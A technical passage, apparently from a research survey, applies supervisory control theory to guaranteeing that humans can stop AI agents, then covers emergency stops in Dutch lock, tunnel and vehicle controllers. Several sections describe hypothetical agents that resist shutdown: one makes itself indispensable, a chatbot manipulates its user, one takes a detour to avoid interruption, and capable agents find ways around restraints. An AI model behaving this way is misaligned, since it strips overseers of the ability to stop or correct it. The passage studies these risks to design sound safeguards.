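Together these conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is not negative. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutting down, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. Hence $E[U] \ge E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$.

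Caution prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never have reason to stop it. The original shared record has this problem on a small scale, because a human who sees that a write is under way has a good reason not to press stop. The requirement that no stop may lead to X prevents this. A supervisor can enforce this form of caution, and it covers every history, whereas Carey and Everitt's condition concerns an average.

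Vigilance is much harder to express as a requirement on states. A plant can record that the agent has sent a report, and a supervisor can disable *write* until then, but no state of the plant records that the human has understood the report. Carey and Everitt acknowledge the deeper problem that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Anyone who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a way to stop the agent.

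They also show that an agent can shut down at the right moments without being under control. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user's request, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It shuts down whenever it should, but a user who just wants it to obey cannot make it do so. Even shutdown instructability permits some manipulation if the agent does enough good to make up for it. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

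### Separate goals and the limits of checking

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can make a reward-maximising agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions throughout a class of environments that contain an off action, an action that lets the agent replace its reward with a higher one, and harmful states that the reward function scores as positive. Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate objectives, weighted so that safety outranks the task. The agent should wait for the human's approval, preserve access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and only then do its task well.

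Nayebi's off-switch objective closely resembles override availability. It scores a state 1 if a human's order to switch off would lead to shutdown from there, and 0 otherwise, and penalises any action that changes the expected score. A supervisor excludes the states that score 0 instead of penalising the agent for approaching them. It can also enforce the wait for approval by blocking each action until an approval has occurred. It can enforce truthfulness only in part. If the plant's state includes the facts a message describes, the supervisor can block a false message, but a true message chosen to keep the human calm would pass. Such a message would also satisfy Nayebi's definition of truthfulness, which requires only that every sentence be true.

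Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. The proof constructs an agent that runs an arbitrary computer program and violates the conditions only if that program finishes. A general checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable. The problem becomes tractable if the checker looks only a limited number of steps ahead.

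Supervisory control theory avoids this obstacle differently, by using a plant with finitely many states, so a search can determine whether the supervised system will ever reach a forbidden one. If the agent runs inside a harness, the search's answer holds even when the agent is an arbitrary program, provided the plant model is accurate.

### Does a supervisor need a motive?

One might reply that none of these incentives apply to a supervisor, because it is a map from histories to sets of permitted events, so it has no goals and gains nothing by avoiding a stop. A similar argument works for MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that Thornley describes. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and cannot prevent them from doing so, so it does not matter what, if anything, it wants.

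The argument works for MuZero because none of its moves affects the off switch. In the original shared record, some of the agent's actions put the off switch out of reach. The supervisor there has no motive either, yet it leaves the agent no way to finish a task except through M. The lack of a motive therefore protects the override only if the plant allows the override in every unstopped state that the supervised system can reach, which is the override availability condition.

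The supervisor also leaves the choice among permitted events to the agent. In the repaired plant without the availability requirement, both *write* and *detour* are permitted in state 1. If training has rewarded the agent for finished tasks, it may come to choose the detour because nobody can interrupt a task there. The agent doesn't have to want anything in a human sense for this to happen. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) counts an agent as goal-directed if it behaves much as it would if it were maximising some objective. He argues that if such an agent is capable enough and treats its goal as settled, the possibility of an override lowers its expected success at almost any goal, so it gains by making an override less likely.

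Clark concedes that it is disputed how many real systems fit this description. He also notes that the incentive reverses if the agent is uncertain about its goal and treats the human's order as information about it, provided the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational. In Carey's game, an error in the reward function can prevent this reversal. A faulty system that is not hard-coded to obey ignores the shutdown order, because the order gives it no reason to stop under its mistaken reward function.

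Even a supervisor can have something like a motive to avoid the override if the engineer asks for the supervisor with the lowest expected cost instead of the most permissive one. Suppose, in the repaired plant, that a human interrupts a direct write with probability $p$, that each interruption costs 1, and that a detour costs $d$ more than a direct write. A supervisor that minimises expected cost will disable *write* whenever $p$ is greater than $d$, and every task will then go through M. Frequent use of the stop therefore increases the incentive to avoid it. The engineer can prevent this by making override availability a requirement that the algorithm applies before it compares any costs.

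There is still disagreement about how far to rely on restraints of this kind. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interrupting AI agents, concludes that where nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulation should turn to permissions and external layers that do not need the agent's cooperation. A supervisor in a harness is such a layer. Soares and colleagues are sceptical of restraining an agent that has an incentive to resist. They compare it to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, and they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around restraints that seemed solid to its designers. In the shared-record example, the agent would have a second way to get out of reach that is missing from the transition table, and it would use that route while the supervisor kept refusing *detour*.

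## Making the halt happen: forcing, delay and unseen signals

In the repaired record, a stop during a write leaves the agent in state R (interrupted), where the supervisor permits *undo* but cannot force it. A supervisor that can only forbid events cannot stop the agent from waiting there, because waiting is not an event in the model.

### Forcing an event before the clock ticks

*Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems* (Brandin and Wonham, 1994) added a global clock to the theory and represented the passing of time by an event called *tick*. It defined a forcible event as one that pre-empts *tick*. A supervisor cannot stop the clock, but it can make a forcible event happen before the next *tick*.

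Every other event has a lower and an upper time bound, counted in ticks. According to *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2013), a lower bound typically represents a delay in communication or in carrying out a command, and an upper bound is often a hard deadline set by the requirement or physical necessity. An event with an infinite upper bound may never happen. A supervisor can forbid only these events, because forbidding an event means being able to hold it off forever.

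If the agent can wait, an accurate model gives *undo* no upper bound and makes it forcible. An upper bound of three ticks would guarantee, within the model, that the agent leaves R in time, but it would misdescribe the plant.

The controllability condition changes accordingly. Let $E_G(s)$ be the set of events that the plant can produce after the string $s$, and $E_K(s)$ the set of those that the requirement $K$ allows. Let $\Sigma_f$ be the set of forcible events, and let $\Sigma_u$ contain the uncontrollable events other than *tick*. Then $K$ is controllable in the timed sense if every $s$ in $\overline{K}$ satisfies

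$$E_G(s) \cap \Sigma_u \subseteq E_K(s) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(\textit{tick} \in E_G(s) \setminus E_K(s) \;\Rightarrow\; E_K(s) \cap \Sigma_f \neq \emptyset\big)$$

The first part is the old condition. The second part allows the requirement to exclude a tick only when it also allows a forcible event that can happen instead. Brandin and Wonham showed that a maximally permissive supervisor still exists.

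Suppose the agent must leave R within three ticks of the stop. The supervisor can first let the agent act by itself, then force *undo* before the fourth tick if the agent is still in R after the third. If *undo* were not forcible, the supervisor could not prevent the fourth tick. The algorithm would remove the state in which the agent has spent three ticks in R, then the states with two, one and zero ticks, and finally state 2, because *stop* leads from there to R. The supervisor would have to forbid *write* again, and since override availability already rules out the detour, the agent could not finish any task. The same happens if *undo* is forcible but has a lower bound of four ticks, because a supervisor can force only what the plant can do at that moment.

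Anyone who labels *undo* forcible therefore claims that some component can carry it out without the agent's cooperation. A harness cannot make a language model propose *undo*, so it needs its own code to restore the old version.

Timed models are also larger, because each state includes the current value of every event's timer. The repaired record has seven states. If three of its events had timers that run from 0 to 10, the timed model could have up to 9,317 states ($7 \times 11^3$).

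Forcing can also create a conflict between supervisors that run side by side. One might forbid *undo* because nobody may change the record after a stop, while another relies on forcing *undo* to meet the deadline. Supervisors free of this conflict are called "jointly coercive", and Wonham and colleagues report that separate supervisors for a timed system need this property to succeed. The method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues avoids the problem by starting from a single supervisor for the whole system and splitting it up. Each forcible event gets an automaton that determines when to force it, and each event the supervisor can forbid gets another. Together, these automata behave exactly like the original supervisor. Each is typically much smaller than the original, so an engineer could inspect the one responsible for *undo* separately.

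### Forcing without a clock

Golaszewski and Ramadge, in *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events*, had extended the untimed theory in 1987, but in their version of controllability a supervisor could offer only a single forced event at a time. Reniers and Cai worked out the general case in 2024. They call a requirement $K$ forcibly controllable if, after every $s$ in $\overline{K}$, at least one of two conditions holds:

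- Every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce after $s$ keeps the system within $\overline{K}$.
- $\overline{K}$ allows at least one forcible event after $s$, and no event that is not forcible.

The first condition is ordinary controllability. Under the second, an uncontrollable event could break the requirement, but the supervisor forces another event to happen first. Reniers and Cai prove that, for any nonempty set $K$ of marked strings of the plant, a nonblocking supervisor can achieve exactly the marked behaviour $K$ if and only if $K$ is forcibly controllable. Unions preserve forcible controllability, so a largest solution again exists, and computing it takes no longer in the worst case than ordinary synthesis.

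In an untimed model, forcing *undo* in R matters only if another event could occur there. Suppose the log needed for the undo can expire, so the uncontrollable event *expire* leads from R to X (corrupted). Without forcing, the algorithm has to remove R and then state 2, so the supervisor must disable *write*. If *undo* is forcible, it pre-empts *expire* and the supervisor can permit *write*.

The algorithm has to keep track of the states it saves in this way. If a later round finds that *undo* leads to a removed state, the supervisor can no longer force *undo* to prevent *expire*, so the algorithm must remove R.

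Reniers and Cai also show that forcing can make a supervisor more permissive. In one of their examples, two machines work in sequence, and the second must take each part before the first finishes another. A classical supervisor does not start the first machine while a part is waiting, because it cannot stop the machine from finishing. A forcing supervisor may start the first machine, because it can make the second take the waiting part before the first finishes. This works only if the forced event always occurs before the uncontrollable one.

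### Outrunning the human

A supervisor that won such a race against a human's stop would defeat the override. In the original shared record, a stop during a write corrupts the record, so the classical supervisor forbids *write*. Now suppose *written* is forcible, because the supervisor can make a write finish at once. The requirement never to reach X is then forcibly controllable with *write* permitted, because in state 2 the supervisor forces *written*, which pre-empts *stop*. No human can then interrupt a write.

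Override availability, as defined earlier, does not prevent this. In state 2, *stop* is possible in the plant, and nobody has disabled it or relabelled it as controllable. But the earlier argument that a stop possible in the plant is also possible in the supervised system relied on the supervisor always permitting uncontrollable events. With forcing, the engineer has to impose the requirement on the supervised system itself: for every $s$ in $L(f/G)$ that does not contain *stop*, the string $s\,\textit{stop}$ must also be in $L(f/G)$.

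In other applications, engineers want to pre-empt uncontrollable events. Al-Rousan, Wang and Lin (2025), in *Modular Control of Discrete Event System*, design controllers to prevent cascading failures in power grids, where one overloaded line trips and overloads the next. A controller cannot forbid a trip, but it can prevent one by cutting off some customers' supply in time. The paper explicitly assumes that forced events pre-empt uncontrollable ones. A controller for the whole grid might take too long to compute its response, so the method uses local controllers that draw on information from neighbouring nodes. The team tested it in simulations of standard networks with 30, 118 and 300 nodes. A line trip and a human's stop are mathematically the same kind of event, so the engineer has to specify which may be pre-empted.

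Brandin and Wonham's timed theory already contains a suitable restriction. Reniers and Cai report that the theory distinguishes strong pre-emption, in which a forced event takes priority over any other event, from weak pre-emption, in which it takes priority only over the tick. Under weak pre-emption, *stop* remains possible even while the supervisor is forcing an event, as the first part of the timed condition requires. State 2 of the original record is therefore still unacceptable.

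An untimed model can have the same protection if the engineer exempts the override from pre-emption. The ordinary controllability condition then applies to *stop* after every string, whether or not the supervisor is forcing, and Reniers and Cai's second condition excludes only the other non-forcible events. Their argument about unions still holds, so a largest solution exists. The table compares the possibilities, with *undo* forcible in the repaired record and *written* forcible in the original.

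| A forced event can pre-empt | Can *undo* prevent *expire* in R? | Can *written* outrun *stop* in state 2? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
| only the tick | yes, if *undo* is possible before the tick that makes *expire* possible | no |
| any event | yes | yes |
| any event except *stop* | yes | no |

The exemption still lets a forced halt pre-empt whatever the agent is doing. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, give emergency shutdown as a reason for studying forcing, since the supervisor must then force a halt ahead of normal operation, whatever else is pending. On the running system, the exemption means that the harness must never ignore a press while it is carrying out a forced action.

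### Presses that the supervisor does not see

A supervisor can respond to a press only if it learns of it. So far it has seen every event. To drop this assumption, divide the events into observable and unobservable ones, and let the projection $P$ erase the unobservable events from a string. If *press* is unobservable, then

$$P(\textit{begin, press}) = P(\textit{begin}) = \textit{begin}$$

and the supervisor must permit the same events after both strings.

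This is a serious problem when the supervisor is responsible for the halt. In the earlier plant with separate press and halt events, the agent must take no new action after a press. This rule allows *write* after *begin* but forbids it after *begin, press*. If the press does not reach the harness, the harness cannot tell these two sequences apart, so it has to refuse *write* after both. For the same reason, it has to refuse *begin* at the start, so the agent never does any work.

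A requirement $K$ that contains all its prefixes is observable if this kind of conflict never arises. For all strings $s$ and $s'$ in $K$ with $P(s) = P(s')$, and every event $\sigma$,

$$s\sigma \in K \ \text{ and } \ s'\sigma \in L(G) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s'\sigma \in K$$

Ramadge and Wonham state the corresponding theorem. For a nonempty $K$ of this kind within $L(G)$, a supervisor that observes only $P(s)$ can achieve $L(f/G) = K$ if and only if $K$ is controllable and observable.

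The repaired record passes this test even if the supervisor never observes *stop*. A stop in state 0 or 1 takes the agent to H, where no event is possible, so it is harmless that the supervisor still permits *begin* or *write*. After *begin, write*, the supervisor cannot distinguish state 2 from R, but it can forbid *push-on* and permit *undo* in either case, because neither event is possible in state 2. A stop that acts directly on the plant does not depend on the supervisor observing it, which is a strong reason to wire the override to the plant rather than rely on a controller that must first receive a message.

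### Why the best supervisor may no longer exist

The union of controllable languages is controllable, but the union of observable languages may not be observable. For example, suppose network maintenance cuts off the stop signal, and the agent must not write once the signal is off. The harness can allow or refuse the maintenance, but it cannot observe when it begins.

One supervisor refuses the maintenance and permits *write*, while another allows the maintenance and forbids *write*. Both are safe, and neither is more permissive than the other. Their union would permit a write before the maintenance begins but not after, and no supervisor can enforce that without knowing when the maintenance begins. An engineer has to choose between them, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

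Wonham and colleagues point out that settling for a supervisor that cannot be extended is not much help, since a designer generally doesn't know where to look for one. A program can check in polynomial time whether a requirement is observable. But constructing a supervisor for an observable requirement takes more than polynomial time, on the usual assumption that P and NP differ.

The earliest remedy is a stricter property called normality. A requirement is normal if one can always decide from the observed events alone whether a string the plant has produced belongs to it:

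$$K = L(G) \cap P^{-1}(P(K))$$

Here $P^{-1}(P(K))$ contains every string that looks to the supervisor like some string in $K$. Every normal requirement is observable, and unions preserve normality, so a largest controllable and normal behaviour exists. But normality lets the supervisor forbid only events that it can see. In the maintenance example, this leaves only the supervisor that forbids *write*, although refusing the maintenance would have been equally safe. Relative observability, a later property, is less strict than normality. Unions preserve it too, and it lets a supervisor forbid events it does not see.

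Ramadge and Wonham illustrate how restrictive normality can be with two vehicles on a one-way track of four sections, where one of the crossings between sections has no detector. The vehicles must never be in the same section. The supervisor keeps the second vehicle in the station until the first has entered the last section, even when there is free track between them.

### Forcing without seeing everything

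Tong and Cai combined forcing with partial observation in July 2026. To isolate the effect of forcing, they consider a supervisor that can force events but not forbid them. For each observation, the supervisor chooses a set of forcible events. If the plant can produce any of them at that moment, one of them occurs and pre-empts all other events. Otherwise, the plant continues freely.

This rule lets a supervisor give a standing order. After *begin, write*, the supervisor can choose the set {*undo*} without knowing whether a stop has occurred. The order has no effect in state 2, where *undo* is impossible, but in R it makes the agent restore the old version at once.

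A standing order to *halt* would not work if the plant can halt at any time. After *begin*, a harness that did not receive the press cannot distinguish a pressed agent from an unpressed one, so it must either force *halt* in both cases, which ends every task, or in neither, which leaves every press unenforced.

Tong and Cai's condition for avoiding such conflicts is forcing consistency. For each observation, a single set $F$ of forcible events must work for every allowed string with that observation. If the plant can produce any event in $F$ after such a string, the requirement must allow next exactly the events in $F$ that the plant can produce. If the plant can produce none of them, the requirement must allow every event the plant can produce. They prove that a supervisor can achieve a nonempty requirement by forcing alone if and only if the requirement is forcing consistent.

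A supervisor that can choose a safe event to force in each case may still be unable to achieve the required behaviour exactly, because the same order may suppress harmless events after other histories. In one example plant, three histories look alike to the supervisor, and an unsafe event can occur after only one of them. Forcing a safe event after that history keeps the system safe but also removes a harmless alternative after another.

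Unions do not preserve forcing consistency either. Suppose a plant takes one of two routes that the supervisor cannot tell apart. Each route offers a safe next step and an alternative, which is harmful only on the second route. One supervisor forces the first route and leaves both steps open. Another leaves both routes open and always forces the safe step. Each permits something the other rules out, but no supervisor can permit everything the two permit without also permitting the harmful step.

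The intersection of two rules that can each be enforced by forcing may also be unenforceable, even when the supervisor sees every event. If each rule requires forcing a different event, there may be no event the supervisor can force that satisfies both. An engineer therefore cannot design for the other rules first and then simply add the deadline for a halt. Tong and Cai leave efficient algorithms, and combining forcing with forbidding, to future work. Their forced events pre-empt all others, so a design for an override would also need to exempt *stop* from pre-emption.

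### Late signals

A press that arrives late is, until it arrives, a press that the supervisor has not seen. Suppose it takes up to $d$ ticks to reach the harness, and a write takes up to $w$ ticks. The agent may begin a write just before the harness learns of the press, so the harness cannot promise that no write will follow a press. It can promise only that the last write will be over within

$$d + w$$

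ticks. With $d = 2$ and $w = 3$, this is five ticks. If the harness can interrupt the write and force an *undo* that takes one tick, the bound falls to three. No choice of supervisor can reduce it below $d$.

Commands also take time to reach the plant. *Networked Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) measures this delay in ticks, and the supervisor has to enable each controllable event early enough for the plant to execute it on time. The delay makes the worst case for an override worse, because the agent may still act on a permission that was already on its way when the press arrived.

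Delay is harder to handle when several supervisors, each with its own partial view, exchange messages. Wonham and colleagues report a proof that the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Narrower versions of the problem have yielded useful results.

### Lost and forged signals

If a stop press can get lost without a trace, the supervisor has to treat every silence as a possible press. In a timed model, the supervisor can observe clock ticks, so the harness can require a regular *renew* signal from the human's side and refuse new actions when none has arrived for, say, five ticks. A lost *renew* signal then causes an unnecessary halt, whereas a lost stop signal would let the agent continue when it should have halted. This design requires the halted state to be safe.

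An attacker may also suppress or invent signals. *Attack-Resilient Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) models the attacker as a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events or commands and outputs an altered version. Sensor attacks change what the supervisor observes, and actuator attacks change the effect of its commands.

For sensor attacks, the method builds the supervisor from the requirement and an inversion of the attacker, which recovers the original sequences that could have produced an altered one, so the supervisor can base its decisions on what may have happened. The paper concludes that such a supervisor can counter sensor attacks but can only partly counter actuator attacks. Research on the subject continues, for example in *Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2026).

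Any such guarantee holds only for attackers that behave as the model allows. If an attacker can erase every press and leave no other sign of it, *press* is unobservable. By the theorem on observability, no supervisor can then enforce a specification that requires different control decisions depending on whether a press occurred. The defender has to add a second channel that the attacker does not control, or connect the stop directly to the plant.

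A forged *stop* interrupts a task but does no other damage in the repaired record. A forged *resume* or *renew* is worse because it sets an agent working against a human's order. The harness should therefore act on a *stop* at once, even if it is unconfirmed. If the engineer has made *resume* controllable, the harness can refuse it until a second channel confirms it.

An attack on the actuators can be modelled by relabelling events. If an attacker can make the plant ignore the harness's refusal of *push-on*, *push-on* is in effect uncontrollable. Without forcing, the algorithm removes R and state 2, and the agent is no longer allowed to write. If the harness can still force *undo* ahead of *push-on* through a connection the attacker cannot reach, the agent can keep writing and a human can still stop it safely.

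## Emergency stops in controllers for locks, tunnels and vehicles

Modern Dutch waterway locks have an emergency stop on the control panel. Engineers have synthesised supervisors for several of these locks, modelling a press of the button as an uncontrollable event. Much of this work comes from Eindhoven University of Technology. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency responsible for the main roads and waterways of the Netherlands, funded it because it has to renovate or replace many bridges, tunnels and locks in the coming decades.

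### Lock III at Tilburg

*Supervisory Control Synthesis for a Waterway Lock* (Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues, 2017) describes a supervisor for Lock III, which has a single chamber with gates at both ends. Culverts let water in at the upstream end, and paddles in the downstream gates let it out. An operator in a remote control centre watches the lock on camera and gives commands with 25 on-screen buttons. Twenty are for normal operation, four stop the gates, paddles or culverts, and one is an emergency stop for everything that moves.

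Each button is an automaton with two states, released and pushed. The events *push* and *release*, which switch between them, are uncontrollable, so no supervisor can disable a stop button. The button also shares no events with the rest of the plant. An operator can therefore push a released button in any state of the lock, as override availability requires. But the model has no event for a broken connection to the control centre, so in the model every press reaches the controller.

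The whole plant has $6.0 \times 10^{32}$ states and is subject to 234 requirements. Most requirements set a condition on a single event. For example, a gate may open only if the water is level on both sides of it and the gates and paddles at the other end are closed. A laptop synthesised the supervisor in a few seconds. The software stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that encode yes-or-no functions, so it did not have to list the states one by one. The supervised system still has $6.0 \times 10^{24}$ states. Within the model, it satisfies every requirement, can always reach a marked state, and is as permissive as possible.

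The rule for stopping an actuator, such as the motor of a paddle, has this form:

$$\textit{halt} \ \text{ needs } \ (\textit{end position reached}) \lor (\textit{stop pushed})$$

Here *halt* is the controllable command that stops the actuator, and "needs" means that the supervisor forbids the command unless the condition holds. Pressing the button permits *halt* but does not require it, so a paddle that kept moving afterwards would not break the rule. The culverts also have a stop button, but in the model their actuator can only open and close, so it has no *halt* command for the button to permit.

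In practice, the halt comes from the control program that engineers derive from the supervisor. Goorden, Moormann and colleagues explain in *The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis*, a survey of the Rijkswaterstaat project, that this program triggers events rather than just permitting them. Synthesis alone does not ensure that the program behaves well. The program also needs finite response, meaning it always runs out of events to trigger, and confluence, meaning it settles in the same state whatever order it triggers them in.

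The published rules for Lock III show why finite response matters. A gate may start to open while the open button is pushed, and may halt while the stop button is pushed. If both buttons are pushed, these rules permit *halt*, then *open*, then *halt* again, so a program that triggers every permitted event might alternate between the two forever.

Lock III was still under construction, so Reijnen and colleagues could not test the supervisor on the lock itself. They first simulated the lock with moving water and realistic timing, and found that unsafe commands had no effect. They then generated code for a test rig with 14 buttons and a display of the lock, and observed no anomalies. The rig had simpler gates than the real lock and no sensors to confirm what the traffic lights showed.

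A later analysis found a mistake in the stop requirements. Goorden and colleagues describe a table showing which components of Lock III share a requirement. The four ordinary stop buttons do similar jobs, so their rows should look alike, but the third button's row clearly differed. In several requirements, the engineers had copied the fourth button's name where the third's belonged. In a rule like the one above, this would make the halt depend on the wrong button. Synthesis does not catch such an error, because the actuator can still stop at its end position and the system remains controllable and nonblocking.

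### The Algera complex

The Algera complex near Rotterdam combines a lock with a bridge whose deck swings upwards. In *Modeling for Supervisor Synthesis*, Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues synthesised a supervisor that controls its 80 actuators using 96 sensors and 63 operator commands. Unlike the Lock III model, theirs combines the button commands to open, stop and close a component in one automaton with three states, so a new command replaces the old one. The emergency stop has its own automaton, with the states activated and deactivated, and its events are again uncontrollable.

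Rijkswaterstaat's written requirements state that when the emergency stop is active, moving components have to stop and cannot start opening or closing. The ban on starting is easy to formalise because the supervisor can forbid the commands to open and close. The requirement to stop is harder because an event has to occur, not just be forbidden. Reijnen and colleagues gave each moving component an emergency halt, which the supervisor permits when the operator has activated the emergency stop or given an ordinary stop command. As at Lock III, the formal version allows components to stop but does not force them to.

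A stricter translation of the requirement, forbidding every state in which a gate is moving while the emergency stop is active, would have kept the gates from ever opening. An operator can activate the stop while a gate is moving, and no supervisor can prevent this, so the synthesis algorithm would remove every state in which a gate moves. A deadline for the halt, together with a forcible halt event, would come closer to what the engineers meant, but the model they used for synthesis does not represent the passing of time.

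Reijnen and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis cannot in general guarantee that something will happen. They suggest checking separately whether the actuators are always allowed to stop when somebody presses the emergency button. Their own results seem to show that they are, because synthesis added conditions only to opening the gates and closing the paddles. The emergency halt therefore remains available to every moving component while the emergency stop is active, but this does not guarantee that the control program will issue it.

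The team tested the supervisor on a simulation, using the normal operation and emergency stop tests from Rijkswaterstaat's factory acceptance tests. They did not run the tests for component malfunctions. One test failed because a safety requirement was missing. The gates at the seaward end could close while the lights inside the lock were still green, meaning that vessels could leave. Rijkswaterstaat has since added the requirement to its own list.

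Goorden and colleagues report that code generated from a synthesised controller has controlled a rotating bridge at Tilburg in real operation. The code ran on a safety controller, an industrial computer that checks its own hardware for faults, so the program had to be split into a regular part and a safety part.

### Large plants and the stop button

An emergency stop makes it harder to divide a large synthesis problem into smaller ones, because it affects almost every moving part. Multilevel synthesis groups components that share requirements, computes a supervisor for each group, and combines the groups step by step. At Lock III, the stop buttons share requirements with most of the plant, so the method leaves them until the last step, which produces a relatively large supervisor. Goorden and colleagues avoid this by including the stop buttons in each group that needs them. The supervisors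 for Lock III then have $7.7 \times 10^8$ states in total, compared with $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ under the original multilevel method.

The number of states is a poor predictor of synthesis time, as the figures for the Algera complex and a road tunnel show.

| System | Plant states | Requirements | Time for one supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algera lock | $1.2 \times 10^{34}$ | 306 | 2 seconds |
| Algera bridge | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 155 | 114 seconds |
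| Algera lock and bridge | $2.3 \times 10^{57}$ | 491 | 2,080 seconds |
| Heinenoord tunnel, full model | $1.87 \times 10^{226}$ | 1,668 | too large to compute |
| Heinenoord tunnel, reduced model | $1.48 \times 10^{87}$ | 1,312 | 19.4 seconds |

The bridge has far fewer states than the lock, but its computation took much longer, partly because the size of a binary decision diagram depends heavily on the order in which it represents the plant's variables. For Lock III, a bad order can lengthen the computation from a few seconds to a few hours.

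The First Heinenoord Tunnel, south of Rotterdam, has two tubes for road traffic. Its supervisor must close the tunnel automatically when sensors detect an emergency, so the external stop can come without a human order. To reduce the model, Goorden and colleagues used the dependency graph mentioned earlier, which has an arrow from component A to component B if a requirement allows A to do something only when B is in a certain state.

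Suppose the components share no events, each can get from any of its states to any other, and the requirements restrict only controllable events. If the arrows form no loop, and each restricted event has a single condition that the components mentioned in it can satisfy, no component can get permanently stuck. A component without outgoing arrows, such as a button, can move freely, so it can reach whatever state the next component up the chain needs. That component can then move too, and so on up the chain. The requirements then already form a maximally permissive supervisor, and synthesis would add nothing. A loop can leave components stuck. For example, if two doors may each open only when the other is open, neither can open once both are closed.

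The tunnel model contains loops, but the engineers could leave out every component from which no chain of arrows leads to a loop. This reduced the problem from 492 components to 157. Multilevel synthesis also produced supervisors for the full model in about 220 seconds, but the check that they do not block one another ran out of memory.

For Lock III too, synthesis added no restrictions beyond the written requirements. This saves computation, but the controller then contains the rules exactly as the engineers wrote them, including any mistakes, such as a stop rule that refers to the wrong button.

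### The Princess Marijke locks

*A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke* (Groote and Volk, 2025) contains a stronger treatment of the stop command. The Princess Marijke complex, between the Rhine and the canal to Amsterdam, consists of two locks and a movable flood barrier. Groote and Volk wrote the controller by hand, in 374 lines of a specification language, instead of synthesising it. They then used model checking, in which a program examines all the behaviour of a model to determine whether a requirement holds. The model has $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ states. All 53 requirements hold, and proving each took between four minutes and 31 hours.

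The controller always forwards a stop command to the barrier and sets the barrier's traffic lights to red, because this specification allows no other action once the command arrives. One of the 53 proved requirements is that the controller sends the stop instruction, which the rules for Lock III and the Algera complex do not require. The proof does not cover the barrier's movement, since a motor may fail to respond. Groote and Volk model such failures, along with broken lights and sensors.

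A flood barrier that stops halfway does not hold back the river, so stopping is not always safe. Groote and Volk therefore also prove that the operator can always order the barrier to close, if necessary by first ending the emergency and setting the lights to red. When closing the barrier, the controller does not wait for sensors to confirm the colour of the lights, because otherwise a single broken lamp could cause a flood. But the lights must actually show red when the barrier opens.

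An earlier controller for the same complex, which Reijnen and others synthesised in 2019, could start the barrier's engines during an emergency stop. The supervisor permitted this because nobody had specified that the barrier must not move in emergency mode. The developers missed this in their simulations and learned of it only when Groote and Volk pointed it out.

The Dutch national standard requires the lights to turn red when an emergency begins, but Groote and Volk could not establish whether an operator may turn them green again before it ends. The experts they asked called the question interesting and relevant but did not answer it. Groote and Volk allowed it because the earlier controller did, although they find it unnatural.

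Groote and Volk worked mainly from public information, so their proofs apply to a reasonable controller for the complex, not to the software that runs it. They also found mistakes in their own specification while checking it. They mention similar models of other infrastructure, including A.A.T. Beers's December 2025 master's thesis on the control system of the Maeslant barrier.

### Vehicles that bring themselves to a stop

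An automated car may have to stop without a human order, because it cannot rely on a passenger who has not been driving to take over at short notice. In *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle*, Krook, Kianfar and Fabian (2020) synthesised the planner that decides when such a car should stop. It was for an electric research vehicle at KTH, a university in Stockholm, that had to drive from one car park to another. If the car's positioning system fails, the car should follow a prepared route to a safe stop, and it should brake as hard as possible only if no such route is available. The failure is an uncontrollable event, so it has the same role in the model as a press of an emergency stop button.

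Krook and colleagues made one planner with supervisory control theory and another with reactive synthesis, which starts from a formula in temporal logic. The first has 116 states and the second 73, and each took less than a second to compute. The team compared the two planners by inspection.

The supervisory planner allows everything the reactive planner allows and more, but it does not choose among the permitted actions. After a positioning failure, for example, it permits the safe stop, but another program has to select it. That program may also have to decide whether to act or wait. For instance, requesting a new route is pointless once the safe stop has begun, but a general-purpose program has no obvious way to determine this. The reactive planner makes these choices itself and is guaranteed to bring the car to one of the desired outcomes if the assumptions about the car's surroundings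 hold.

Krook and colleagues formalised the rule about hard braking incorrectly, in the same way for both methods. The reactive planner's behaviour still looked right because it happened to brake hard only when no safe stop was available. The supervisory planner allowed more behaviours, including hard braking when a safe stop was available, which revealed the mistake.

### Errors in the plant model

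A proof about a supervised system applies to the model, and Krook (2019) notes in *Correct-by-Construction Tactical Planners for Automated Cars* that modelling errors invalidate it. The safe-stop study revealed one such error. The reactive planner stopped the car by removing its current route, and in the model the car stopped instantly. The real vehicle needs some distance to brake, so Krook and colleagues added a requirement that the planner not remove the route while the car is driving.

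Their models leave out most of the car's motion. An earlier, handwritten planner had passed checks against a model that included braking distances for different speeds. For synthesis, routes of varying length would have produced too many states, so the new planners distinguish only between driving and standing still. The proof assumes that another part of the car never overshoots the end of a route. If it does, the proof does not guarantee where the car stops.

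A model can also allow events that never happen in the real plant. In an example from Reijnen and colleagues, a pump fills a tank and a sensor measures the water level. The level can rise only while the pump is running, and the model has to state this explicitly. Otherwise, a supervisor that kept the pump off forever could pass the nonblocking test, because the tank could still fill in the model. Reijnen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that real systems can deadlock for this reason even after being proved deadlock-free.

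The same error could hide a problem after an emergency stop. Suppose the stop halts a gate halfway, and the model allows the closed-position sensor to switch on at any time. In the model, the gate can then reach its closed position even if the supervisor never lets the motor restart. The Algera model excludes this because its sensor can switch on only while the gate is closing.

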